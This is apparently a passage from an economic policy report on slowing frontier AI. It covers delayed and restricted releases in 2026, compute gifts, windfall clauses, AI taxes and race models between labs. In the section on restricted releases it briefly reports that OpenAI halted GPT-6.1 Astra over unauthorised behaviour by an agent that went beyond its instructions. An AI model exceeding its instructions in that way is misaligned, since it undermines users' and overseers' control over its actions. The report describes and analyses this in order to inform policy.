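Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one it recommends for everyone, and Global News attributes the difference to pressure from investors to keep up. A lab that waits alone falls behind its rivals, but a law requiring all labs to wait would leave their relative positions mostly unchanged.

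An outsider would have trouble confirming even the 14 days. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which jobs count as safety work, and that the essay names nobody who checks whether capability researchers have used the model. An evaluator working inside the company could check this with a log of the jobs run on the model. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have so far given their evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised.

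### Restricted releases in 2026

A lab can also finish a model and then limit who uses it. Three companies did this in 2026, for different reasons and lengths of time.

| Model | Restriction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Limited release in April | Amodei says the company held Mythos back from February to June |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Selected organisations first, from 3 September; strongest hacking skills only for a small group | Wider release planned within days, in a version that refuses advanced requests about hacking |
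| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Public release planned for October, then shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra was available by early December |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Restricted access when announced on 30 September | Four Gemini 4 models rolled out between mid-October and 18 November |

When Anthropic announced the Mythos preview, it judged the model too dangerous for the public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes that model's staged release, and Axios reported the limits on its strongest cyber capabilities in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). 9to5Google covered Google's new model in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). The dates of the later Gemini models come from *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account on the partisan site Freedom Bunker.

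OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, and said it had to balance the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Choosing trustworthy customers would not have solved the problem, because the danger came from the model itself as well as from people who might misuse it. Customers probably lost less from the halt than the model's test scores would suggest, because somebody has to watch an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

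Anthropic has since gone beyond restricting a single model and paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at catching misuse, and some launches have slipped, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The pause is recent, since Tech Trenches lists two Anthropic releases, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. As of early December, the company had not announced an end to it.

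### The quality gap

A lab can copy a trained model's weights at almost no cost, and one more user takes nothing away from the others. Economists call such a good non-rival. But each answer takes scarce compute, so the value lost by keeping a user out is at least partly offset by the compute this frees for other uses.

Users who can't get the best model use the next best one, so they lose the difference in value between the two, which is much less than the whole value of the withheld model. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report without AI, six with the best model on sale and five with a model its maker is holding back. The restriction adds one hour to her work, although the withheld model would save her five hours compared with using no AI. The next best model may come from the same lab or a competitor, and its price may differ.

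Scarce compute makes the loss even smaller. Suppose a lab can handle 1,000 tasks a day, and each task is worth $10 to customers with the old model and $12 with the new one.

| | Tasks a day | Value to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| New model, same compute per task | 1,000 | $12,000 |
| New model, 50% more compute per task | 667 | $8,000 |

If both models need the same compute, restricting the new one costs customers $2,000 a day. If the new model needs 50 percent more, switching everyone to it would leave customers worse off, because the lab could no longer serve them all. The lab should then use the new model only for tasks where it is worth at least 50 percent more than the old one. A staged release can therefore be a way to ration compute, and outsiders may not be able to tell how much of a restriction is due to safety and how much to a compute shortage.

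The gap also closes with time. If a withheld model is three months ahead and competitors improve steadily, the gap shrinks steadily to nothing over those three months, and users lose about half of what they would have lost if it had stayed constant. After that, they lose nothing more by not having that model, though they might have had a better one if the lab had been able to build on what it learned from releasing the first. According to Amodei, Mythos was several months ahead, so the hold on it may have lasted for much of the time the gap mattered.

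There are no good measurements, in money, of the gap between a new model and the one customers already have. Test scores can mislead, because users may not prefer the model with the highest score. thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is intelligent but has regressed in many forms of usefulness, and he mostly still uses Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September. Losing access to the newer model would have made little difference to his work. The developer who writes Tech Trenches says he avoided the newest model for most of the year. These are two people's opinions, but they illustrate how a new model can be worth no more than the old one to some customers.

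The gap is large for others, such as a security researcher outside OpenAI's chosen group, who can't use Astra's strongest hacking skills and may find that an older model fails at the same job. Someone who uses Astra to draft letters loses nothing from that limit. Blocking one kind of request, as OpenAI does, therefore probably deprives users of far less than withholding the entire model would, provided the classifiers and refusals work and don't block too many harmless questions.

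### Revenue and feedback

A lab that delays or restricts a new model loses the extra amount customers would have paid for the better model. Some of that money goes to competitors, which hurts the lab but isn't a loss to society. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American labs would lose revenue if they held new models back for longer, but that the revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese labs. Customers might stay with the American models they already use.

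Customer feedback is harder to replace. Customers try tasks that no tester thought of, and they find faults and useful applications that help the lab improve the next model. A small group of early users can provide some of this feedback, but if they all come from one field, such as computer security, the lab learns little about how the model handles accounting or medicine.

Unlike a postponed training run, a restricted release leaves the lab with a model that its own researchers can use while the public waits. ChinaTalk does not count release delays as pacing, since they don't slow the growth of capabilities. They also give competitors less to learn from. Anthropic's 14-day wait, by contrast, keeps the model out of capability research but need not delay its sale. A release delay mainly slows what society gets from AI, while slowing the growth of capabilities requires a lab or a law to limit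 internal use.

Anthropic has paused general releases and, according to Global News, also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. During that delay, its own staff, like outside users, faced a gap in quality between the models they could use and the one being held back.

### A head start for defenders

The main argument for restricting access to a model with strong hacking skills is that defenders can use it first. The model can find software flaws for attackers as well as defenders. If software makers get access two months before criminals do, they can repair flaws that would otherwise be open to attack on the day of release.

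According to Mathur, Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Amodei says such numbers are representative of what AI is uncovering across the industry. The figure is self-reported and doesn't separate serious flaws from trivial ones, so it can't be used to estimate the value of the fixes. Still, if other large companies have anything like that many issues, a few months' head start on fixing the flaws could prevent a lot of damage. Much of the benefit would go to people who never use the model, such as patients of a hospital whose software supplier has fixed a flaw.

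The head start can last no longer than the lab's lead, because attackers can turn to a competing model once one is good enough. It also depends on whether the lab can keep people out. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. In that case, at least some of the people the restriction was meant to exclude had access to the model while honest users went without it.

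Some repairs take much longer than a few months. thezvi describes a joint appeal by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, other companies and the US government for a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Organisations must replace encryption in a great many systems to make this move. Early access to a model helps them find the weak points, but most of the work remains. Small organisations outside the chosen group may not learn what to fix before the model, or one like it, is widely available.

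Early access therefore helps most when the defenders who have it can repair flaws quickly and pass the repairs on to everyone else. If they fix the worst flaws first, each further week of restricted access helps less, while users outside the group still have to use a weaker model. A lab could weigh these two effects to decide when to widen access, though it would need to know how fast its partners are fixing the flaws they find.

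### Who gains from restriction

Critics say such limits protect the leading companies. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that if only labs with large legal teams can afford to comply with the rules, incumbents can write them and shut out new competitors. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its public offering, can easily pay for government testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period, while a smaller lab trying to reach the frontier would pay the same overhead with a fraction of the funds.

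This is a fair objection to requirements with a fixed cost. A $20 million test is trivial for Anthropic but may be a serious expense for a lab with $200 million. The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which takes time rather than money. Under Amodei's proposal, the waiting period applies to models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones, so a lab that is still catching up would rarely have to wait. It causes the most delay for the leading labs whose new models speed up research the most, which would tend to narrow their lead.

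Restricted releases can favour incumbents in another way. A lab choosing who gets a model first will probably pick large, established organisations that it knows and whose software many people use. If these organisations get only help with security, their smaller competitors lose little and may benefit from the repairs. But organisations that can use the model for all their work also gain a commercial advantage unrelated to safety. A lab can reduce this advantage by limiting early users to defensive work, if it can distinguish that work from their other uses.

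## Giving compute and profits to others

A lab can also give outsiders compute or access to its models now, or promise them a share of any future profits. The recipients gain what the lab gives up, so society's loss is smaller than the lab's. Society still loses if the recipients use the resources less well than the lab would have, or if labs and their investors build less because they expect smaller returns.

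### When moving compute raises total output

Moving a unit of compute raises total output if the unit adds more in its new use than in its old one. Each extra unit usually adds less than the one before, so a user with a lot of compute tends to get little from its last unit. Total output is highest when the last unit adds the same amount in every use, a condition economists call equal marginal returns.

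Suppose a lab has 90 units of compute and outside researchers have 10. Each side's output is the square root of its compute, as in Gan's formula for the pace of research. The lab then gives away 10 units.

| | Lab 90, outsiders 10 | Lab 80, outsiders 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's output | 9.49 | 8.94 |
| Outsiders' output | 3.16 | 4.47 |
| Total | 12.65 | 13.42 |

The lab's output falls by 0.54 and the outsiders' output rises by 1.31, so total output rises by 6 percent. At the starting split, one more unit of compute adds three times as much output outside the lab as inside it. Further transfers keep raising the total until each side has 50 units of compute. If output were proportional to compute, the transfer would not change the total.

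The example assumes that outsiders use compute as well as the lab does. If they get half as much from the same compute, the best split is 80 and 20, but the total is only 1 percent higher than at 90 and 10. If they get less than about 41 percent as much, moving the ten units to them lowers the total.

Some experiments also need a minimum amount of compute. If the smallest useful one takes 30 units, outsiders with 20 produce nothing, and the lab has given up ten units for no benefit. Poor coordination can also make the transfer a net loss. If the outsiders are ten groups who unknowingly run the same experiment, going from one unit each to two raises what they jointly learn from 1 to 1.41, a gain of 0.41 that is smaller than the lab's loss of 0.54.

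The table also adds the two outputs as if they were the same thing. A lab makes stronger models, while outsiders might develop vaccines or find faults in those models, so the total depends on how much one values each.

If outsiders got three times as much from a unit of compute as the lab does, one would expect them to outbid the lab for it. Unlike companies, academic safety researchers mostly can't do that, because few people will pay them for results that benefit everyone. The case for giving compute away is therefore strongest when the work has large benefits that the people doing it can't sell.

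### Compute and credits that labs have given away

The largest recent gift is to the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the UK government announced on 24 October 2026. The lab is an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is contributing £100 million. According to its announcement, carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in compute and model credits, and Anthropic will provide "up to" £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* gives Anthropic's share as a flat £100 million. Google DeepMind is offering its scientists' time and hopes to provide access to its models, without specifying a sum.

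CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* compares a pledge of £100 million, or about $134 million, with Anthropic's operating expenses last year, which were more than $12 billion. At its rate in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends $134 million on compute in a little over two days.

Even that overstates the cost, because labs normally value credits at the price customers pay. Anthropic earns nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of serving cost, so its credits would take about $20 million of compute to honour, or roughly eight hours of its compute spending.

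That $20 million is only the cost of the chips. Because Anthropic is short of compute, the free users may displace paying customers, and in the worst case it loses sales equal to the full list price of the credits. It will probably lose less, because the customers it turns away first are likely to be those who pay least, and the biosecurity lab may not use all its credits. If the lab spreads its use over several years, Anthropic can also order capacity for it in advance.

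Credits are less flexible than chips or cash. Outsiders can use them to query a finished model, but not to study its weights or train their own, so credits suit vaccine research better than some kinds of safety research. They also do little for a group without the staff to use them. The UK lab can hire people with its public money, which makes the companies' gift more useful.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a related programme, in which the company sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, for trusted developers who build tools against biological threats.

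Labs have given much smaller amounts to outside AI safety research. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists started an AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million. That December, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside work on alignment, about as much as it spent on cloud compute every 13 hours in 2024. These grants were mostly cash, so unlike credits, they cost the donors their face value.

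Governments supply some compute too. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, which gives researchers compute, data and models from federal agencies and companies. Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety and related subjects. In the UK, the government's Sovereign AI programme offers selected start-ups up to 1 million chip-hours each on public supercomputers. If those chips were as fast as H100s, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done the work of one start-up's maximum allocation in about 35 minutes. When a government buys the chips, taxpayers bear most of the cost, although the extra demand may slightly raise the price labs pay for chips.

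All these transfers are far smaller than the ten units in the example. If a lab has 999 times as much compute as outsiders, then under the square-root rule, moving a first small amount raises total output even if outsiders produce only 4 percent as much with the same compute. The rule is unreliable at such an extreme, because a tiny allocation may be too small for any useful experiment. Still, the labs could probably give several times as much before the next unit would be worth more inside the lab, at least where outsiders have good researchers and projects ready to run.

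### The windfall clause

O'Keefe and others proposed the windfall clause in 2020 as a way to spread the benefits of AI widely. A company that signs one promises to give a large part of any extreme profits from AI to good causes. It pays nothing unless those profits arrive, so the promise takes no compute from research today. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether such a promise could also make AI development safer.

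Their model adds the clause to an existing model of an AI race:

1. Each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a company down, so the highest score, capability minus safety, wins.
2. The prize is worth 1 to the winner, or nothing if there is a disaster. If the winner avoids disaster, each loser gets 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, is 0 if a company is just as happy for a rival to win and 1 if it considers that as bad as a disaster.
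3. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake it only by being at least *Δ* less safe. Winning would then be worth at most *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up prefers to lose as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can be that safe and still win.
4. Under the clause, the winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize. Each company values the donated part at 1 − *d*, whoever wins. The number *d* is 0 if a company likes the donation as much as winning the prize itself and 1 if the donation is worth nothing to it.

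The donated part is worth the same to winners and losers, so the companies compete only over what remains. The clause therefore acts as if it had lowered enmity, and the leader's safety becomes

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{\lambda e}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose *e* is 0.5, *d* is 0.3 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The formulas then give these results.

| Share of the prize pledged | Leader's safety | Value to the leader | Value to the runner-up |
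|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 68% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Without a pledge, there is a 60 percent chance that disaster destroys the prize. The leader does better by giving away two thirds of the prize if that makes it certain than by keeping all of it at those odds. Donating more than 68 percent adds no safety, so the leader would rather stop there.

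In this example, the leader knows how far ahead it is, but Bova and colleagues also looked at companies that sign before they know who will lead. In their main case, with two companies and an *e* of 0.5, pledging the entire prize makes both better off if *d* is at most about 0.4. That limit rises as the race gets more dangerous, such as when more companies join, because each company has more to gain from avoiding a disaster. They found that companies rarely want to leave the clause once they learn their positions, though the leader may want to negotiate a smaller pledge.

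#### When the clause fails

The clause takes effect only after every competitor has signed, so that no company gives up profits while a rival keeps all of its own. A single company can therefore block the clause. A leader so far ahead that it is already fully safe would have a reason to block it, because it would give up part of the prize without preventing any disaster.

Companies that sign a clause to share profits may still doubt that the winner will pay, because a company with AI powerful enough to earn those profits might also be able to obstruct the courts. Rivals who expect this will race as hard as they would have without the clause.

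The most serious weakness is that the clause works only if companies care about the donations. For a company that values only its own profits, *e* and *d* are both 1, so *λ* is also 1 for any pledge short of the whole prize, and the clause doesn't make the leader any safer. Such companies would have to share the prize with one another instead, so that losers receive money they want, but competition authorities might object.

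The model also leaves out any benefit from getting AI sooner. A safer leader has a lower score, which means it develops AI more slowly, but the model doesn't count this delay as a loss. It can therefore show that a clause might be worthwhile because it prevents a disaster, but not how much would be lost through slower progress.

A windfall clause would probably reduce investment. If a company has a 1 percent chance of making $10 trillion and pledges half, its owners lose $50 billion on average. Investors who buy shares for that chance will pay less for them, so the company will raise less money for chips. OpenAI had something like a windfall clause from 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and assigned the rest to its non-profit parent. In December 2024 it wrote that investors would need conventional equity to provide as much capital as it now required,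 and it removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but the episode suggests that investors consider extreme outcomes when deciding what to pay for shares.

### Taxing compute or tokens and sharing the proceeds

A government can compel every lab within its borders to share, so the labs don't all have to agree. Taxing profits is difficult for now. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* adds that a tax on a true windfall would not discourage the investment behind it, but that such windfalls are hard to capture and substantial revenue may be years away. Many proposals therefore tax the compute that labs buy, the data centres that house it or the tokens their models process.

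A compute tax affects research most directly. If a lab with a fixed budget had to pay a 10 percent tax on top of the price of compute, it could buy 9 percent less. With Gan's elasticity of 1/2, that would slow its research by nearly 5 percent. The slowdown would be smaller if chip makers and cloud companies cut their prices to offset part of the tax.

Opponents of a compute tax focus on lost investment. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, argues that it would slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad while doing little for workers. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that such a tax discourages the investments that make AI cheaper and more widely available, and that anyone who wants to redistribute should tax what AI produces instead. Both arguments are plausible about the direction of the effect but don't establish its size, which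 depends on how easily companies can move data centres and how much of the tax suppliers absorb.

Senator Ron Wyden's draft bill would tax the gross receipts of data centres and deny them several tax breaks, as Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) explains. The draft mentions a low single-digit rate but doesn't set one. According to Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy*, such a rate could push total taxes on data centres above 100 percent of their profits in some parts of the country. Cato generally favours lower taxes, but this is possible because receipts are much larger than profits. Before other taxes, a 3 percent tax on receipts takes 30 percent of a data centre's profit if its margin is 10 percent, and 60 percent if its margin is 5 percent. Companies would not build a data centre if they expected to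 pay more in tax than it made in profit.

Senator Mark Warner's narrower plan would stop AI data centres from deducting the cost of their equipment immediately. Akin cites an estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. That is about $3 billion a year, or roughly half of what Anthropic alone spent on compute in one quarter, so the plan would probably have a modest effect on investment. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a tax that rises with a data centre's energy use, partly to compensate households for higher electricity bills.

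Token taxes fall on the use of models. Investor Mark Cuban suggested a charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens and estimated that it could raise up to $10 billion a year, according to Head Topics' *Collecting a Tax on AI Tokens to Manage Rapidly Growing AI Infrastructure*. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, replied that customers might move to foreign services.

A fixed charge per token would soon become too high as prices fall. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens is a 10 percent tax when those tokens cost $5, but it doubles the price if they come to cost 50 cents. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites Dave Friedman, another critic of token taxes, who observes that prices per token have fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year. The paper also advises against taxing tokens based on its own simulation, in which lasting profits come from owning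 the model and the brand rather than from the number of tokens.

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax set as a percentage of the bill, for example 10 percent, which avoids the problem of falling prices. They would tax only final consumers and exempt businesses that use AI to make something else. Korinek and Lockwood also distinguish final services from productive investment in Brookings' *Future tax policy*. Korinek discloses there that he holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's economic advisory council. The exemption protects investment but would reduce revenue. Without it, a 10 percent tax on everything Anthropic sold in the first half of 2026 would have raised $1.6 billion.

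Irwin and colleagues rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a tax on computing operations. These ratings are judgements, and Irwin and colleagues list deadweight loss among the things researchers still need to model. Revenue estimates such as Cuban's and Warner's are easier to produce than estimates of lost investment, which require knowing what companies would have built without the tax.

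The proposals also differ in who would get the money. Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, and help create work for people who lose out. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would set up a sovereign wealth fund and pay Americans directly or as Congress decides, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends earmarking the revenue so that it reaches the intended recipients, as California did with part of its tobacco tax. None of these uses replaces the research that a lab would have done with the money, whereas compute given to outside scientists as credits is still used for research.

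Governments could also give people shares in AI companies. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) favour this approach, along with a basic income financed by taxes on capital, in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. If AI eventually did all essential work, they expect hardware to be scarcer than the software that runs on it, so most income would go to the owners of chips and robots, and a tax on tokens would raise little. Broad ownership could give people part of that income without a high tax that drives capital abroad. But if a government takes the shares from companies without paying, investors will expect it to do so again, which could discourage them much as a tax would.

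## What rivals do when one lab slows

When one lab slows down by six weeks, the frontier may slip by six weeks, by less, or not at all, depending on how far ahead the lab was and how its rivals respond.

### Delay and lead

A lab's lead is the time its nearest rival needs to reach the same level of ability. If the leader delays its next model and its rivals hold their pace, the next advance at the frontier arrives later by the length of the delay or the lead, whichever is shorter.

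| Position before a six-week delay | Frontier slips by | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Three months ahead | 6 weeks | 7 weeks ahead |
| Three weeks ahead | 3 weeks | 3 weeks behind |
| Three weeks behind | nothing | 9 weeks behind |

If a lab with a three-week lead delays for six weeks, its rival takes the lead after three, and the remaining three weeks set back only the lab that delayed. Those weeks may still help that lab, for example if it needs them to protect its weights from theft, but they give nobody else more time to prepare.

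Repeated delays use up the same lead. If a lab is 13 weeks ahead and delays four models in a row by six weeks each, it loses 24 weeks of its own progress, but the frontier is delayed by only 13 weeks.

None of this is leakage, which is the part of one lab's restraint that is undone because rivals do more. A rival that holds its pace does only what it would have done anyway. Leakage comes on top, and a small change to the rule allows for it:

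$$\text{slip} = \min(D,\; L - R)$$

*D* is the leader's delay, *L* is its lead, and *R* is the time the nearest rival gains because the leader slowed. If the leader delays by six weeks and the rival gains one week, the frontier arrives two weeks later when the lead was three weeks, and the full six weeks later when the lead was three months. With a three-month lead, the rival would have to gain more than seven weeks to shorten the frontier's delay. If *R* is larger than *L*, the frontier arrives earlier than it would have if the leader had not slowed.

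### How rivals might speed up

A rival could rent the chips that a slowing lab no longer needs. Suppose Anthropic had rented out 5 percent of its compute for six weeks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Anthropic's total compute at one million H100-equivalents or more at the end of 2025, so 5 percent would be about 50,000. If OpenAI had used all of these chips for research, its research compute would have grown by about 6 percent. With Gan's elasticity of 1/2, OpenAI would have gained little more than a day of progress over the six weeks.

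Larger transfers do happen. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, for up to $15 billion a year, a price that also covers part of a second site. Colossus 1 would add about 30 percent to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, which would speed up its research by 14 percent and gain it seven weeks over a year. xAI did not do this for safety reasons, but a lab that gave up a data centre for those reasons could speed up a rival just as much.

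A lab that orders fewer chips for years also leaves more for others. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, though it calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data. Suppose one of the five holds 10 percent of the total and gives up some chips, and all other users take them in proportion to what they already have. The other four labs hold less than 40 of the remaining 90 percent, so they would get less than 45 percent of those chips. Smaller AI companies, or the systems that recommend videos and advertisements, would get the rest.

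The labs' real share would probably be higher, because they are growing faster than other users. Supply was also tight in 2026, and the hourly price of using a chip had risen by about 30 percent by May, so few chips would sit unused. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two labs start with 20 percent of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total and hold about 80 percent within five years. By then, most of the chips that one of them gave up would go to the other. Chip makers could limit this leakage by producing less when demand falls.

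Rivals can also hire a slowing lab's researchers, for whom competition is fierce. According to Epoch AI, Mark Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to researchers Meta wanted to recruit and offered them enormous pay. Some researchers will want to leave a lab that postpones its most ambitious work, but others prefer a cautious employer. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward.

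### How rivals might slow down

Amodei calls this effect a "Race to the Top". If it works, *R* is negative, because rivals copy the leader's caution as well as its products. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he has a stake in the conclusion. thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. He also argues that Anthropic's own race toward superintelligence draws others into racing there too.

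Followers also slow down when they have less to copy. If a lab three weeks behind the leader loses two more weeks this way, the frontier slips by five weeks instead of three. A leader that slows its own training but keeps publishing its best methods doesn't gain this extra delay, because its rivals can use those methods at once.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that other heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, voiced support for slowing down after Amodei's September essay. But Google, where Hassabis runs the AI lab, kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released its newest, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November and says it ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google must have trained most of that model before Anthropic disclosed its delay in late October, so the release isn't evidence of leakage. We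 won't be able to see whether rivals responded to the delay at all until at least another generation of models has come out.

### Why each lab spends too little

A lab that spends more on safety bears the full cost but shares the benefit with its rivals. In one example, two equal labs compete for a prize of $100 billion, which a disaster would destroy. The chance of avoiding disaster is 90 percent. Either lab can raise that chance by one percentage point by moving compute into safety, but doing so lowers that lab's performance by 5 percent. If only one lab does this, its chance of winning falls to 48.7 percent, as in the earlier example from Jensen and colleagues.

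| Which labs spend more on safety | Lab A's expected prize | Lab B's expected prize | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $45.0 billion | $45.0 billion | $90 billion |
| Only A | $44.3 billion | $46.7 billion | $91 billion |
| Both | $46.0 billion | $46.0 billion | $92 billion |

Both labs do better if both spend more on safety. But A loses $0.7 billion if it alone spends more, and if A spends more, B earns $0.7 billion more by not matching it than by matching it. So each lab has a reason not to raise its safety spending, whatever the other does. The numbers are invented, and they include only the labs' own losses from a disaster. Including everyone else's losses would make the best level of safety spending even higher.

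*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper about competition between states, attributes the same pattern to competition combined with harm to outsiders. Each side rushes because it expects the other to benefit from going first.

### A lead as a budget for safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known formal model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Bova and colleagues later added the windfall clause to this model. In the original, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. If losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety level equals its lead.

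More competitors make the race more dangerous because they shrink the leader's lead. Suppose each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 1. The average gap between the best two teams is one third with two teams and one sixth with five, so average safety falls from 33 to 17 percent. These percentages depend entirely on the model's scale and don't measure real risk, but it is plausible that safety falls as the number of competitors grows.

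*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Artificial general intelligence then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does.

The paper also finds a critical market size above which firms race to general intelligence even though the expected value of reaching it is negative, because each would rather be first than let another firm be first. In smaller markets, firms can expect to gain from reaching it. Giving every firm more resources always makes general intelligence arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. A limit on compute would therefore slow progress in any market, but could raise or lower the risk depending on the market's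 size.

### When dearer compute makes AI safer

In Jensen and colleagues' model, labs buy less compute for both performance and safety when it gets more expensive. The cut in safety compute makes a disaster more likely, but the system is also weaker and therefore easier to keep safe. Whether the overall risk rises depends on which effect is larger.

Performance grows with compute to the power *β*, and safety grows with compute to the power *α* but shrinks with performance to the power *θ*. If labs halve both kinds of spending, the odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of

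$$2^{\,\theta\beta-\alpha}$$

so they improve only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. With *α* and *β* both at 1/2 and odds of nine to one, or 90 percent, halving all compute raises the chance of safety to 91.5 percent if *θ* is 1.5 and lowers it to 88.3 percent if *θ* is 0.5. A tax that made compute dearer for every lab could thus reduce safety as well as progress. Nobody knows which case describes real AI systems.

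Prices can also differ between labs, for instance when a government subsidises compute for a weaker competitor. Jensen and colleagues simulate two labs, one twice as productive as the other, and let one buy compute at half price. When *θ* is high, meaning that better performance makes safety much harder, helping the weaker lab makes AI less safe because the gap narrows and both labs cut corners on safety to compete. Helping the stronger lab does less harm and can improve safety, though at the highest values of *θ* subsidising neither is best. When *θ* is low and each lab can cause a disaster on its own, helping the weaker lab is better.

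In a model by Jensen and colleagues, subsidising a lab that is only slightly more cautious than its rival often lowers safety, because the rival responds by taking more risks. Whether favouring the more cautious lab improves safety depends largely on how much more cautious it is. This works against the common view that a responsible lab should stay at the frontier so that a careless one doesn't take its place. Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove the results, so exceptions are possible.

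### When firms can slow down together

In these models each lab chooses once, so none can respond to a rival's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh allow two firms to change speed at any time. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed that is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster may end both firms' profits at any moment, and the danger grows or stays the same as the firm moves further above it.

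A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. In one example, racing at full speed instead of keeping pace with safety adds 1 to a firm's rate of profit growth if the rival's speed stays the same. If both firms race, each firm's progress cuts the other's gain to 0.5. The result depends on how 1 and 0.5 compare with the risk of disaster, expressed as a constant rate.

| Risk of disaster while racing | What firms do |
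|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | They race |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | They may race or may keep pace with safety |
| Above 1 | They can keep pace with safety, and racing for ever is no longer stable |

In the middle range, the danger is too great for racing to benefit the firms jointly but not great enough to make one firm slow down on its own. Suppose the risk is 0.9. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, two equal firms that keep pace with safety are each worth 0.40 per unit of current profit, while two that race are each worth 0.345, so both would gain about 16 percent by keeping pace with safety. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing is worth only 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would be worth if it raced too, so it races.

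The same slowdown can benefit the leader if its rival will stop once it has caught up. In this model, the leader must be willing to give up its lead, because the follower keeps advancing until the two are level. Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader won't do this if capabilities are already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, because it would have to wait too long for safety to catch up and would face the danger the whole time.

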